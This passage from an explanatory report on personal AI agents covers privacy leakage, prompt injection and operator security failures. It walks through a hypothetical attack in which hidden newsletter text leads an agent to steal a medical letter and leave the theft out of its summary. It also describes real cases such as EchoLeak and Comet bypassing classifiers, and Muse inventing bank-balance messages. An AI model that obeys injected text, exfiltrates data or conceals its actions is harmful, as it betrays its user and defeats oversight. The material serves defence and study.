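*PrivacyBench* (2025) reports a much better result from a simple instruction of this kind, which cut average leakage to 5.12%. That test used conversations with planted secrets, whereas Wang and Zhang's agents had to search whole mailboxes and chat histories. An instruction to keep secrets is probably easier to follow when the secrets are easy to recognise, but the two tests differ in too many ways to be sure. In *InferPriv*, an instruction reduced both open disclosure and revealing hints, but some hints remained.

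Stricter instructions can stop agents from completing tasks. *GapLeak* (2026) tested web agents in three frameworks and found that defensive instructions restricting what the agents could look up or submit reduced disclosure, but also reduced the number of tasks they finished. If Ruth forbids her agent to give out any health information, it won't leak the allergy, but it also won't be able to book the appointment.

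### Filters and audits

Another approach limits the private data given to the model that talks to outsiders. In AirGapAgent, which Eugene Bagdasarian and colleagues proposed in 2024, one model has access to the user's data and the task, and selects what the task requires. A second model receives only that selection and deals with the outside world. For Sam's appointment, the first model would pass on his name, date of birth, symptoms, allergy and the free slots in his calendar. The second model could not mention the divorce to the receptionist because it would not have received that information.

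The filter's weakness is that it has to predict what the task will need. If the receptionist asks for an insurance number that the filter held back, the agent must either ask Ruth or fetch more data. In *GapLeak*, agents that lacked information turned to further sources, which led to unauthorised disclosure in all three frameworks. With an incomplete summary and a website that the researchers had manipulated, the agents finished only 41.1% of tasks. A filter that is too strict can therefore cause both failed tasks and data leaks, unless something stops the agent from going around it.

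Wang and Zhang let the agent read freely and check what it sends. Of the 28 tools in their test, only the seven that write to another service can leak anything, so the check sits there. It works in two stages:

1. After each round of reading, a second model lists the pieces of information the agent has just seen, and describes each one by the five parameters of contextual integrity.
2. Before a message goes out, the second model compares it with the list. It lets each item through, replaces it with something vaguer or blocks it.

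In the second stage, the school would learn that Sam has "an appointment", but not the name of his specialist. Wang and Zhang tried the audit with three rules. The table gives averages over five models. AI judges scored helpfulness from 0 to 3.

| Condition | Tasks with a leak | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 46.8% | 2.60 |
| Privacy instruction | 43.0% | 2.64 |
| Audit: does this identify somebody other than the user? | 26.5% | 2.55 |
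| Audit: does the task need this? | 19.7% | 2.59 |
| Audit: is this flow appropriate (contextual integrity)? | 17.8% | 2.59 |

When the researchers only wrote the same three rules into the agent's instructions, leakage averaged 40.7%, compared with 21.7% when the audit enforced them on the same models. Wang and Zhang suspect that most of the benefit comes from spelling out each flow rather than from being able to block it, but they have not tested this separately.

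The choice of agent model also matters much less once there is an auditor. Two models that were 22.7 percentage points apart without protection came within 1.6 points of each other when they shared an auditor. An operator could therefore make all its agents safer at once by improving the auditor, but it would have to run a second model alongside each agent.

On average, the audit barely reduces helpfulness, but it fails badly in some cases. In one task, it repeatedly made a message vaguer until the message no longer answered the question. The first stage also failed to list 29.5% of the protected facts that the agent had read, and the second stage cannot block a fact that is not on the list.

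An audit of this kind might not have protected Robb either. Muse's Sentinel already checks outgoing traffic, and a check only for whether Robb had allowed replies would have let the address through. A check based on contextual integrity would have needed the information that he had not agreed to the visit. The false "Yep I'm here!" and the wrong price were not privacy violations, so a privacy filter would not have checked for them.

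### Training

Developers can also train the model to judge better what to disclose. In 2025, Guangchen Lan and colleagues did this with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and learns from its scores. The score should rise when a message contains what the task needs and fall when it contains something the recipient should not have, so withholding everything earns no more than disclosing everything. This approach needs no second model at run time, but someone has to decide beforehand what is appropriate to share in thousands of practice cases.

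The results of Guo and colleagues suggest roughly how many more tasks an agent might fail to complete if it had better judgement about what to disclose. Gemini 3.8 Flash completed 99.0% of tasks and Claude Opus 5, in Claude Code, completed 97.1%, but Gemini leaked almost three times as often. The comparison is not controlled, because the two agents differ in much besides their privacy training, but it suggests that a model can become much more discreet while losing perhaps two tasks in a hundred. Even Claude Opus 5 leaked in nearly a third of these cases, which were deliberately difficult.

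## Theft of data through instructions hidden in what the agent reads

Ruth's agent can send the wrong facts to the school by accident, but an attacker can also cause a leak deliberately by writing instructions into something the agent reads. This is called prompt injection. The attacker doesn't need a password, because the agent already has access to Ruth's accounts. Knowing her email address is enough to send the agent text that it will read.

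Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", distinguishes it from jailbreaking in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025). In a jailbreak, a user persuades a model to do something its maker forbids, whereas a prompt injection is an attack on the user.

### Why a model confuses data with commands

Willison named the attack after SQL injection, an older attack on databases. If a website inserts a visitor's text directly into a database command, a visitor can type part of a command into the "name" box and get the database to run it. Programmers solved this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so the database treats the text as a name, whatever it contains.

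Nobody has found an equivalent for language models. As Willison explains, the user's request, the email and everything else end up in one sequence of tokens, the word fragments that a model processes. Software can mark the email as coming from outside, and developers can train the model to give such text less authority. This makes the model less likely to follow instructions in the email, but a cleverly worded email may still succeed. The model also can't ignore the email entirely, because it has to read the email to summarise it.

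Making the agent ignore every instruction in an email would not help, because Ruth wants it to follow some of them, such as a request from Sam's clinic to "please reply with his insurance number". A thief may send almost the same request, so the agent has to judge who is asking and why. Agents often misjudge what to share even when nobody is attacking them.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (October 2025) described prompt injection as a "fundamental, unsolved weakness" in all language models. In December 2025, OpenAI admitted that the problem may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

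### From a stranger's email to stolen data

Suppose Ruth's agent summarises her new mail every morning. An attack could go like this:

1. The attacker sends Ruth what looks like a newsletter. It contains a passage meant for the agent, in type too small or too pale for a person to notice.
2. In the morning, the timer starts the agent. The software adds the newsletter to the text that the model works from, along with the rest of the new mail.
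3. The model treats the hidden passage as part of its task and writes a tool call to search the mailbox for insurance documents.
4. The software checks Ruth's permissions. She has always allowed the agent to read her mail, so the search runs and Sam's referral letter enters the text.
5. The model writes a second tool call that sends the contents of the letter to the attacker.
6. The model writes the morning summary and leaves out the search and the letter. Ruth reads it over breakfast and notices nothing.

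The agent used a valid token to read mail it was allowed to read, and Ruth lets it answer routine email at any time, so nobody has broken into anything. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) makes the general point that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing what it is authorised to do there.

An agent that can open web pages can carry out the fifth step without email by putting the stolen text into a web address on the attacker's server, which records every address requested. Loading a picture from such an address has the same effect. Willison considers the possible routes almost limitless, and includes a link that the agent shows and the user clicks.

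The attacker also doesn't have to single out Ruth. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its models Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 points out that an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes and reach every agent that summarises it.

### Willison's three conditions

Theft of this kind needs three things, which Willison calls the "lethal trifecta":

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image that an attacker can influence
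- a way to communicate with the outside world

The theft works only if the agent has access to private data, reads the attacker's text, and can send data out. An agent that reads a hostile newsletter but cannot send anything out may still write a misleading summary, but it cannot leak the user's referral letter.

The conditions are useful because a user can check them without knowing how good the model is. A mailbox meets the first two, since it contains both Ruth's private letters and whatever strangers send her. Allowing the agent to reply meets the third. Willison advises users to avoid the combination entirely, which for Ruth would mean giving up most of what she wanted the agent for.

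### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta turned the same idea into a design rule for developers, published on 31 October 2025, about ten months before it released Muse. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, the rule allows an agent no more than two of these properties within one session:

- **A**: it processes untrustworthy inputs
- **B**: it has access to sensitive systems or private data
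- **C**: it changes something or communicates externally

An agent that needs all three must not run on its own. At a minimum, it needs supervision, either by a person who approves its actions or through "another reliable means of validation".

Property C is wider than Willison's third condition because it covers making changes as well as communicating. The rule therefore also applies when an attacker gets an agent to delete Ruth's mail or cancel Sam's appointment without stealing anything.

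Meta illustrates the rule with an email assistant much like Ruth's. A developer can make the assistant safer by removing any one of three properties.

Without A, the assistant reads only mail from trustworthy senders, such as close friends. Ruth's agent could no longer handle a new babysitter's enquiry or a notice from a company she has never dealt with. The agent would still be exposed if a thief took over her sister's account, or if her sister forwarded the hostile newsletter.

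Without B, the assistant has no access to private data. Meta's example of this setup is an agent that runs in a test environment, where it would be of no use to Ruth's household.

Without C, the agent sends email only to trusted recipients, or after a person has checked the draft. This is the most practical option for Ruth. Her agent could write to the clinic, the school and her sister without asking, but would need approval for any new address, including a thief's. Its browser would also need limits, because it could otherwise send the letter's contents out through a web address.

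### Whether a personal agent can follow the rule

The agent needs all three properties to pay Ruth's electricity bill, because it reads an email from outside, checks her bank balance and pays on a website. It still complies with the rule because it asks her to approve the $140 payment first. Her standing permission to answer routine email does not comply, because the agent reads strangers' messages, has access to her whole mailbox and sends replies that nobody checks.

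Matt Robb's Muse, which answered unknown buyers without asking him, also had all three properties. No attacker was involved in that case, but a hostile buyer could have exploited them.

Splitting the work into sessions helps with some tasks. Meta lets an agent start on the open web without private data and gain access to that data later, provided that it then permanently loses the ability to communicate. Ruth's agent could collect electricity prices from websites, then go offline and compare them with her bills. A dishonest website might still distort the comparison, but it would not receive the bills.

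Starting a new session protects an agent less if the agent has memory. Suppose the agent reads the hostile newsletter on Monday, in a session that cannot send anything, and saves a note based on it. If it reads the note on Tuesday in a session that can send mail, that session contains the stranger's instructions even though it contains no email from a stranger. The rule therefore works across sessions only if the software also treats such notes as untrustworthy.

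A personal agent that reads mail, holds accounts and acts alone therefore cannot satisfy the rule. To comply, it has to ask for approval or give up some of its reading or sending. Meta partly concedes this, writing that some "highly sought-after use cases" would be difficult to fit into the rule, such as a background process, where human approval is "disruptive or ineffective". Muse is largely a background process.

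The rule allows another reliable means of validation in place of the user's approval. Meta said it would research whether automated oversight, including a second agent, could take over the approvals. In Muse, the Sentinel checks outgoing traffic, so Meta could argue that it meets the rule without asking the user each time. That argument depends on how reliable such checks are against someone trying to get past them.

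### EchoLeak, Comet and later cases

Security researchers have demonstrated these attacks on products that people were already using. The best-known case is EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office workers. Copilot had access to emails, stored files, Teams chats and internal documents, according to TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit*. The security company Aim Labs found that a single email could make Copilot leak such data. The attack worked if the recipient later asked Copilot a question and Copilot retrieved the email while looking for the answer, even if the recipient had not opened the email or clicked on anything.

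*EchoLeak*, by Reddy and Gujral, describes how the attack got past Microsoft's prompt-injection classifier and then past a filter that removed suspicious links. The user's browser sent the data out by automatically loading an image whose address contained it, so Copilot did not need a tool for sending email.

Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025, and the fix had reached users by June (Willison, 2025). The flaw was rated 9.3 out of 10 for severity. Customers received the fix without having to do anything, and there was no evidence that criminals had used the attack, according to The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025).

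Comet, a browser from the AI company Perplexity, has a built-in agent that is closer to a personal agent because it works in accounts where the user is already signed in. In August 2025, researchers at Brave, which makes a competing browser, hid instructions in a comment on the discussion site Reddit. When a user asked Comet to summarise the page, the agent looked up the user's email address in their Perplexity account and requested a one-time login code. It then read the code in the user's Gmail and posted the address and code in a reply on Reddit, where an attacker could collect them. Perplexity's first fix was incomplete, and after publishing its findings, Brave reported that a later fix did not fully work either.

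Later in 2025, the security company PromptArmor attacked Antigravity, Google's programming tool. According to Willison, a web page disguised as a technical guide contained instructions in one-pixel type. The agent collected passwords and code from the user's files, then used its browser to send them to a malicious site.

In January 2026, PromptArmor demonstrated a similar attack on Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for working with a user's files. Cowork could reach only a short list of internet addresses, but the list included Anthropic's own service. A hidden instruction made the agent upload the user's files to that service under the attacker's account, where the attacker could download them. A list of trusted destinations offers little protection against theft if the attacker has an account at one of them. Ruth's agent would have the same problem with any shared service, such as a photo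 storage site.

Researchers carried out the attack in all four cases, and no victims are known. This is only somewhat reassuring, because victims have no reason to complain if the agent leaves the theft out of its summary.

Companies' repairs also usually leave the underlying weakness in place. Willison listed 14 earlier cases between April 2023 and February 2025, in products including ChatGPT, Google Bard, Slack and Grok. The companies fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by closing the route through which the data left. The model could still follow a stranger's instructions, so an attacker only had to find another route.

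### How often attacks succeed

Models have become much harder to fool. The most detailed figures come from the system cards that Anthropic publishes with its models. The security company Gray Swan built one of the tests with government institutes in Britain and the United States. It collected 1,804 attacks from public competitions, choosing those that had worked against many different models. The attacks try to make agents leak private data, destroy files or send money. The table shows the chance that at least one attack succeeds within a given number of attempts, as of September 2026.

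| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another company, reached 9.2% after 15 attempts, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%. Fable 5.1 did best when it used tools such as email and worst when it operated a screen, where it reached 4.1% after 15 attempts.

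OpenAI's own tests gave higher success rates for its GPT-5.6 models, but these are not comparable with Anthropic's figures because the attacks and tasks differ. Instructions hidden in emails, web pages and files, the kind of attack that matters to Ruth, succeeded in 2.94% to 3.77% of attempts in August 2026, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. When the attacker typed the instructions as the user, only about 0.05% of attempts succeeded against the Sol model.

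Collections of known attacks also tend to make a model look safer than it is. The Decoder reported that in July, Opus 5 scored 2.0% at 15 attempts on Gray Swan's test, where lower is better. By September, the test had nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks, and the same model scored 4.8%. Anthropic warns that fixed tests can give a false sense of security, so it also uses attackers that learn from their failures.

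One of these is Shade, a Gray Swan program that improves its attacks through trial and error. Anthropic had it attack agents on 40 programming tasks, with 200 attempts at each. Gray Swan then built a stronger version, trained for longer on more varied attacks. Prompt injection probes also protected the models in this table by inspecting what a tool returned before the model acted on it.

| Model (with reasoning on) | Earlier attacker: successful attempts | Tasks broken at least once | Stronger attacker: successful attempts | Tasks broken at least once |
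|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.09% | 5 of 40 | 15.76% | 35 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.39% | 11 of 40 | 18.21% | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2.05% | 18 of 40 | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2.42% | 20 of 40 | 34.09% | 39 of 40 |

Tests of Opus 5 show how much the success rate of prompt injection depends on the attacker. In July, Willison (2026) quoted Anthropic's Boris Cherny as calling the model "very hard to prompt inject successfully". Tests at the time supported this assessment. A better attacker then raised the success rate from 0.39% to 18.21% and succeeded at least once on every task.

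Anthropic considers the stronger test unrealistically generous to the attacker, who can practise on the same tasks used for scoring. It argues that real attackers don't know the system and risk detection with every attempt. This is only partly true of a consumer product, because anyone can sign up for Muse or a dot, fill a mailbox with made-up messages and practise there repeatedly without alerting a victim. They would still not know Ruth's settings and mail.

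Programming also differs from answering email, although Muse does some of both because it writes its own tools. When Shade attacked agents that operate a screen, it succeeded against Fable 5.1 in only two of 2,800 attempts. VentureBeat reported in February 2026 that a single attempt against a screen-operating agent running the older Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time. The success rate rose to 78.6% within 200 attempts, or 57.1% with safeguards.

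### Why small rates still matter

An attacker can usually try more than once. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, it fails with probability 1 − *p*. If the attempts are independent, all *n* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

For *p* = 0.5% and *n* = 200, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 1 − 0.995^200, or about 63%. If *p* is 0.1%, it is about 18%. An attacker can spread 200 hostile emails over a year, and Ruth would not notice one among thousands of other messages.

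Real attempts are not fully independent, so the formula overstates the danger. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives attack success rates for that older model of 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after 100. The formula would predict about 38% after ten and 99% after 100.

Because some tasks are easier to attack than others, the average success rate of a single attempt can overstate the average risk from repeated attempts. Suppose half of an agent's tasks are immune and each attempt on the other half succeeds 1% of the time, for an average of 0.5%. If every task had that 0.5% risk, the chance of a break-in after 200 attempts on each would be 63%. With the uneven risk, the average is 43%, but a user whose daily tasks are in the vulnerable half faces a chance of about 87% on each one.

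An attacker who doesn't care who the victim is can also send one email to many people. The expected number of victims is the success rate times the number of agents that read the email, whether or not the attempts are independent. At a success rate of 0.1%, an email read by a million agents would compromise 1,000 of them on average. Spam filters would stop many copies, and the operator might notice the pattern, but sending the email costs almost nothing.

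With its strongest safeguards on, Fable 5.1 resisted all 1,100 attempts in Anthropic's browser test, ten in each of 110 settings. If those attempts were independent, the true success rate of such attacks could still be as high as about 0.27%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, an attacker who made 200 attempts would have about a 42% chance of succeeding at least once. The test also used attacks that Anthropic had developed against an older model, so a new attack could do better.

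### Training and classifiers

Developers train models to resist attacks by exposing them to examples and rewarding them for staying on the user's task. OpenAI, for example, generates attacks with GPT-Red, a model it trained to find them. Sheasha (2026) writes in *How We Built Safety Into Muse* that Meta trained Muse's model to be aware of prompt injection, but also designed the rest of the system on the assumption that the agent may be under attack. This assumption is right as long as the model resists only some percentage of attacks.

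Classifiers are separate models that look for attacks. Anthropic uses one kind to check incoming material for text that looks like an injected instruction. Another kind checks the agent's tool calls before they run and blocks dangerous ones. An attacker has to get past both, which is harder than getting past either one. Microsoft also marks untrusted material so that its models can recognise it, a technique called spotlighting, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*.

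The benefit of safeguards varies a lot. In browser tests of Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic found that its original safeguards reduced the success rate of attacks only from 8.0% to 7.6%, while improved ones reduced it to 1.4%. Against the stronger Shade attacker, probes reduced the rate for Fable 5.1 from 56.87% to 12.80%. In the screen-operating test, probes did not change Fable 5.1's rate, which was already very low.

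One safeguard can also weaken another. Fable 5.1 has a classifier against misuse for hacking that passes suspicious requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the test with the stronger attacker, about 64% of requests went to Opus 4.8, and every successful attack was among them. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. The comparison is not entirely fair to Opus 4.8, because the classifier may have sent it the most dangerous requests. But a user who thinks the newest model is reading their mail may be relying on an older one when an attack arrives.

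Willison distrusts products that advertise catching 95% of attacks, because in web application security that is "very much a failing grade". If a classifier misses one malicious email in 20, an attacker can send 20 and expect about one to get through. Classifiers are still worth having, since they require no effort from the user and stop careless attackers, but they don't justify giving an agent access to data whose theft would be disastrous.

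### Approval steps

A person who has to approve an action can stop an attack that the model and the classifiers have missed. Meta recommends that agents using its Muse Wonder models get human confirmation before they take irreversible actions, according to *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (Pogorelec, 2026).

This works well for a payment, where Ruth sees a name and an amount, but less well for data, because a disclosure often looks trivial even though it is irreversible. She may see a request to open a web page whose address ends in a long string of letters and digits, and have no way to tell that the string is Sam's referral letter in coded form. EchoLeak would not have produced a request, because it only required a picture to load.

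An approval message is much more useful if it comes from software outside the model and shows the actual data and recipient, because an attacker may be able to influence a message written by the model under attack. Consent fatigue is a danger here too. Meta notes that a design that follows its rule can still fail, for example if a user blindly confirms a warning.

### Fixing the plan before reading

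The defences described so far try to make a successful attack less likely. Another approach is to design the agent so that hostile text cannot determine its actions, even if it fully compromises a model. The best-known example is CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich proposed in 2025 in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*.

Suppose Ruth asks her agent to send Daniel the amount of the latest electricity bill. CaMeL would handle it as follows:

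1. One model sees only Ruth's request. It writes a short program that finds the latest bill, extracts the amount and emails it to Daniel.
2. A second model reads the bill and returns the amount. It has no tools, so it cannot search or send anything.
3. Ordinary software runs the program and keeps track of where each piece of data came from.
4. Before each action, the software checks the data against fixed rules. A rule might forbid sending anything from Ruth's mailbox to an address that a stranger supplied.

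If the bill contains a hidden instruction to forward Sam's medical letters, the second model may well follow it. But it can only return a value to a program that has no step for forwarding letters. The attacker could still falsify the amount, and Daniel would receive the wrong figure.

On AgentDojo, a set of test tasks that includes email, banking and travel, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with provable security, compared with 84% for an agent without the defence. That seems a small loss for a guarantee that does not depend on how clever the attacker is. The repeated-attempts formula doesn't apply to the actions the guarantee rules out. But the protection depends on the quality of the rules, and somebody has to write rules that suit Ruth's household without blocking her ordinary mail.

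Microsoft's FIDES similarly labels data by source and sensitivity and uses the labels to decide which actions an agent may take. According to PYMNTS, FIDES prevents indirect prompt injection deterministically, by fixed rules rather than a model's prediction.

Such designs suit tasks that the user can fully specify in advance, but many of a personal agent's tasks cannot be specified that way. "Answer my routine email" has no fixed plan, because the right action depends on what each email asks for. A developer could give the agent a set of prepared procedures, such as confirming an appointment or declining an invitation, and let the model that reads the email only choose between them. A hostile email could then trigger the wrong procedure but could not add a new one. However, the agent could not help Ruth with any request that the developer had not foreseen.

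Users cannot add this protection themselves. Willison points out that such designs are meant for application developers and don't help someone who combines tools from different makers. Ruth can still split her accounts between separate agents. If one agent reads the open web and strangers' mail, and another with no connection to it handles the bank and Sam's medical records, instructions hidden in a newsletter can reach only the first. She would then have to move information between the two herself.

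## Failures of the systems that host many users' agents

A fault in the operator's computers can leak Ruth's family's data even if she sets every permission carefully and her agent resists every hostile email. She could do nothing about such a fault and would probably not notice it. It could also affect many people at once, because one operator runs the agents of millions.

Muse is a good example because Meta has described its defences in detail, and reporters have since found out how well some of them worked. Sheasha, a vice president at Meta, published the description on 8 September 2026, the day of the launch.

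### How Meta separates Muse users

If Ruth used Muse, her agent would run in what Meta calls the runtime cell, a sealed-off part of her virtual machine. The virtual machine would run on a Meta server alongside other people's. An attacker who hijacked the agent would have to break out of both the cell and the virtual machine to reach another user's files.

Each virtual machine runs Linux and has its own browser and storage. If Ruth's agent follows instructions in a hostile email and runs a harmful program, the damage should stop at her virtual machine.

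The cell protects the rest of Ruth's virtual machine from her own agent, which reads text from strangers and runs programs it has written. The cell's file system is separate from the one that holds her more sensitive data. A program with full administrator rights inside the cell has only an ordinary user's rights outside it. Meta also restricts which requests programs in the cell can make to the kernel, the core of the operating system. For example, they can't change the machine's network settings. But the cell is a container, so it shares a kernel with the rest of the virtual machine, and a flaw in that kernel could let an attacker out.

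Outside the cell, Meta runs the services that a hijacked agent must not control. Some hold the real credentials, so a hijacked agent cannot copy Ruth's clinic password. Another, called hatch-safety after Meta's internal name for Muse, uses separate models and classifiers to inspect the main language model's inputs and outputs. It should catch prompt injections that the main model misses. If it ran inside the cell, a hijacked agent might be able to switch it off.

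The Sentinel checks the agent's contact with the outside world, and the agent cannot override it. If the agent has obeyed a stranger and tries to send out Sam's referral letter, which is already in its context, the Sentinel is the last defence. It does not protect the data from an attacker who reads it directly from the underlying server.

Some data also has to leave the virtual machine. Sheasha writes that Muse sends out limited data for telemetry (reports on how the system is working) and inference (running the language model). Isolating the virtual machines from each other doesn't protect this data once it leaves, and a mix-up could then give one user another user's text.

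Meta ran a private bug bounty programme before the launch and then opened it to everyone. It pays up to $300,000 for valid reports, and up to $130,000 for a prompt injection that affects one user. Meta's staff had also been using Muse with their inboxes and calendars since early 2026, which Sheasha admits "didn't always work out as planned".

### Escapes from the virtual machine

A virtual machine protects other users only if programs inside it cannot get out. Koebler (2026) reports in *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse ‘VM Escape' Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch*, an investigation for the news site 404 Media, that in the weeks before the launch Meta's engineers found several flaws that could have let programs out.

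An escape exploits the software that creates the virtual machines, which in Muse's case is KVM, a part of Linux. KVM handles requests from every virtual machine on the server. If it mishandles a specially made request, a program inside one virtual machine may run code on the server itself. From there, the program may reach the other virtual machines or Meta's internal network.

At least one of the flaws could have let an ordinary Muse user read sensitive internal Meta databases, according to internal documents and an anonymous Meta source. At least one was related to a weakness in KVM that became known in July. Many other companies use KVM, so the mistake was not unique to Meta.

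Meta began a push to fix the problems on 27 August, less than two weeks before the launch. Three executives described it in an internal post on 18 September, citing "a sudden spike in reported KVM escapes". Engineers reduced the number of systems that agents could reach and limited the network addresses that the servers could contact, so that an attacker who escaped a virtual machine would have fewer targets.

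No victims are known, and Koebler points out that a security push is not unusual before a major launch. But according to the post, the work lasted a "handful of weeks and weekends", so some of it probably continued after users had begun connecting their mailboxes. The anonymous source complained of "half-baked protections" and said many senior engineers considered a massive data breach inevitable.

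The executives' post is good evidence that engineers found escapes and that Meta fixed them in a hurry. The prediction of a breach deserves less weight because it is one person's account of what colleagues think. In reply, Meta said it was proud of its work to make Muse "safe, secure and private". Its bug bounty programme treats an escape as the most serious kind of flaw and offers the full $300,000 for one.

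### Flaws that outsiders found

More flaws came to light after the launch. On 22 September, *Meta Muse already has a majorly worrying zero-day security issue* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported that Meta knew of a flaw in Muse but had not commented or released a fix.

Three days later, the technology news site The Information reported a previously undisclosed flaw, based on an internal Meta incident report. Reuters summarises the findings in *Meta bolsters Muse safety warning after security vulnerability found, The Information reports* (2026). An outside researcher had told Meta, through the bug bounty programme, that an attacker could get into a user's virtual machine, including the emails and files there. This would have exposed that user, but the attacker might have been able to repeat it with others. Reuters mentions no case in which anyone did so.

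Meta initially rated the flaw SEV-2, the third-highest of its five levels, which it typically uses for incidents with significant impact. The word "initially" in the Reuters report suggests that Meta later changed the rating, but Reuters doesn't give a new rating or a reason. Meta did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment.

According to The Information, Meta responded to the discovery by adding a clearer safety warning to Muse. A warning can help if an attack depends on a mistake by the user, such as approving a strange request, but not if an attacker can exploit the fault without any action by the user.

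### Shared links in public records

In October, outsiders read private material from Muse without breaking into anything. Muse let users share conversations by link, and the security company Claroc found more than 6,800 of these links in a commercial database, according to TechSpot's *Meta suspends Muse sharing after sensitive documents turn up in shared chats*.

Muse put a conversation's title and a random identifier in the hostname of a web address, the part that identifies the server, such as "example.com". Before opening a page, the browser looks up the hostname in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory. Some companies record these lookups and sell access to the records, so the title and identifier could appear in them. The lookup does not include the part of the address after the slash, which identifies a page on the server, so a secret placed there stays out of the records.

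If Ruth shared a page called "Sam's medication and bedtime" with a babysitter, the page's title and identifier could end up in a database of DNS records when the babysitter opened it. The identifier was too long to guess, but paying customers could find it by searching the database. Meta had asked search engines and AI crawlers to stay away from the shared pages, but this had no effect on the DNS records.

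Claroc had expected collecting the links to take real effort, but wrote that "it took one query". Claroc opened a few hundred pages, usually without needing an account. Most were unremarkable, but others included a small-business owner's loan application, a marketing company's revenue review for its chief executive, and a property investor's report with addresses, mortgages and income. *Meta's Muse AI Agent Caught Leaking Users' Intimate Personal Information* (Wilkins, 2026) also lists bank transactions.

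Claroc told Meta on 8 October, and Meta paused the sharing feature. Muse spokesperson Tracy Clayton said that sharing creates a page that people with the link can open, and that Meta was considering changes to how others could discover the links.

Meta is right that the users chose to share these pages, but someone who sends a loan application to an adviser has not agreed to let strangers find it. Claroc did not ask the users whom they meant to reach. The 6,800 figure counts links, and nobody knows how many led to sensitive material. Claroc found no evidence of misuse, but could not tell whether anyone else had found the links first.

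Muse's virtual machines, cell and Sentinel did not protect the data in this case, because it left through a feature that users chose to use. Checking the format of the links again would have prevented the problem.

### Other people's bank balances

A Meta employee was using Muse to follow the weather and tides for fishing when it also reported his Capital One balance as $2,722.58 and his Charles Schwab balance as $5,899.57. He had never told Muse about any bank account. "I'm afraid it's sending other's bank info to me", he wrote in an internal post quoted in Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (2026). Other employees received messages about a childcare request they had not made and products they had not ordered.

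Reuters reviewed more than two dozen such posts but could not establish whether Muse had shown people real data from other accounts or made-up data (Constantin, 2026, *‘An extreme privacy violation’*). In early November, a member of Meta's Superintelligence team told colleagues that the messages appeared to be hallucinations, or false statements that a language model makes up. Built-in prompts push Muse to contact users between sessions, and it seemed to invent something to write about. He added that the made-up messages tended to be about "the most uncomfortable topics", such as money and security.

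Meta called the cases isolated incidents and told Reuters that many were hallucinations, which it had fixed. In *Surprising messages from the Muse AI agent are unnerving Meta's own employees*, Ma (2026) reports that a spokesperson also said employees use different versions of Muse from the public, with some functions not available elsewhere. Ma writes that the messages "were confirmed as hallucinations", which goes further than the Reuters findings.

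Meta's explanation is plausible. If a prompt tells a language model to send an interesting update and there is nothing to report, the model may well invent one that sounds right. It can invent a balance exact to the cent as easily as a round number. But the explanation covers "many" cases rather than all of them, and the employee who explained the messages described only what appeared to have happened.

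Meta could test the explanation by searching its records for a user with exactly those two balances at the time. Counting in cents, there are a million possible amounts below $10,000, so there are a trillion possible pairs. If all pairs were equally likely, the chance that any of 10 million users had this one by coincidence would be about 1 in 100,000. Real balances are less evenly spread, but a match would still be strong evidence of a leak. If the records were complete and contained no match, the balances were almost certainly invented.

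Some of what unsettled the employees was real. Muse reminded one of them to answer her sister's message on Signal, although she did not remember giving it access to other apps. With help from Signal staff and the AI Now Institute, a research group, Reuters got Muse to read Signal messages on a Mac and, through its access to notifications, on an Android phone. The same requests failed on an iPhone. The messages were the user's own, so the test is not evidence of a leak between accounts. A colleague of the employee who got the reminder had found Muse's notification access on by default, but Meta said Android users must opt in.

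The Meta AI chatbot, an earlier Meta product, had a flaw that let users view other people's private prompts and the chatbot's answers, according to a TechCrunch report reproduced by Dissent (2025) in *Meta fixes bug that could leak users’ AI prompts and generated content*. Sandeep Hodkasia, who founded a security testing company, found the flaw and reported it in December 2024. Meta fixed it within a month and paid him $10,000. The company found no evidence that anyone had abused the flaw.

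A leak between Muse accounts is therefore possible, but nobody has publicly shown that one happened. Even so, the reports helped prompt an investigation by several US states, according to *Montana leads a multi-state probe into Meta’s Muse AI agent* (Vikram, 2026).

### Agents on home computers

Self-hosting avoids leaks between an operator's customers, but a single wrong setting can expose a home installation. Suppose Ruth runs OpenClaw at home and wants to give it instructions from her office. She changes her router's settings to make the agent's control page reachable from the internet, but forgets to set a password. Criminals use programs that scan internet addresses automatically, so they can find the page without knowing who she is. Anyone who opens the page can read the agent's notes and tell the agent to act in her accounts.

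Ruth has no security team to notice the intruder. She also has to install updates herself, whereas Meta can fix every Muse machine without asking its users. Home installations usually run the same few programs, so one flaw can expose every owner who has not updated.

A single flaw in an operator's servers may let a thief reach a very large number of people, whereas home computers have to be broken into separately, although software can do much of that work.

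### One large store or many small ones

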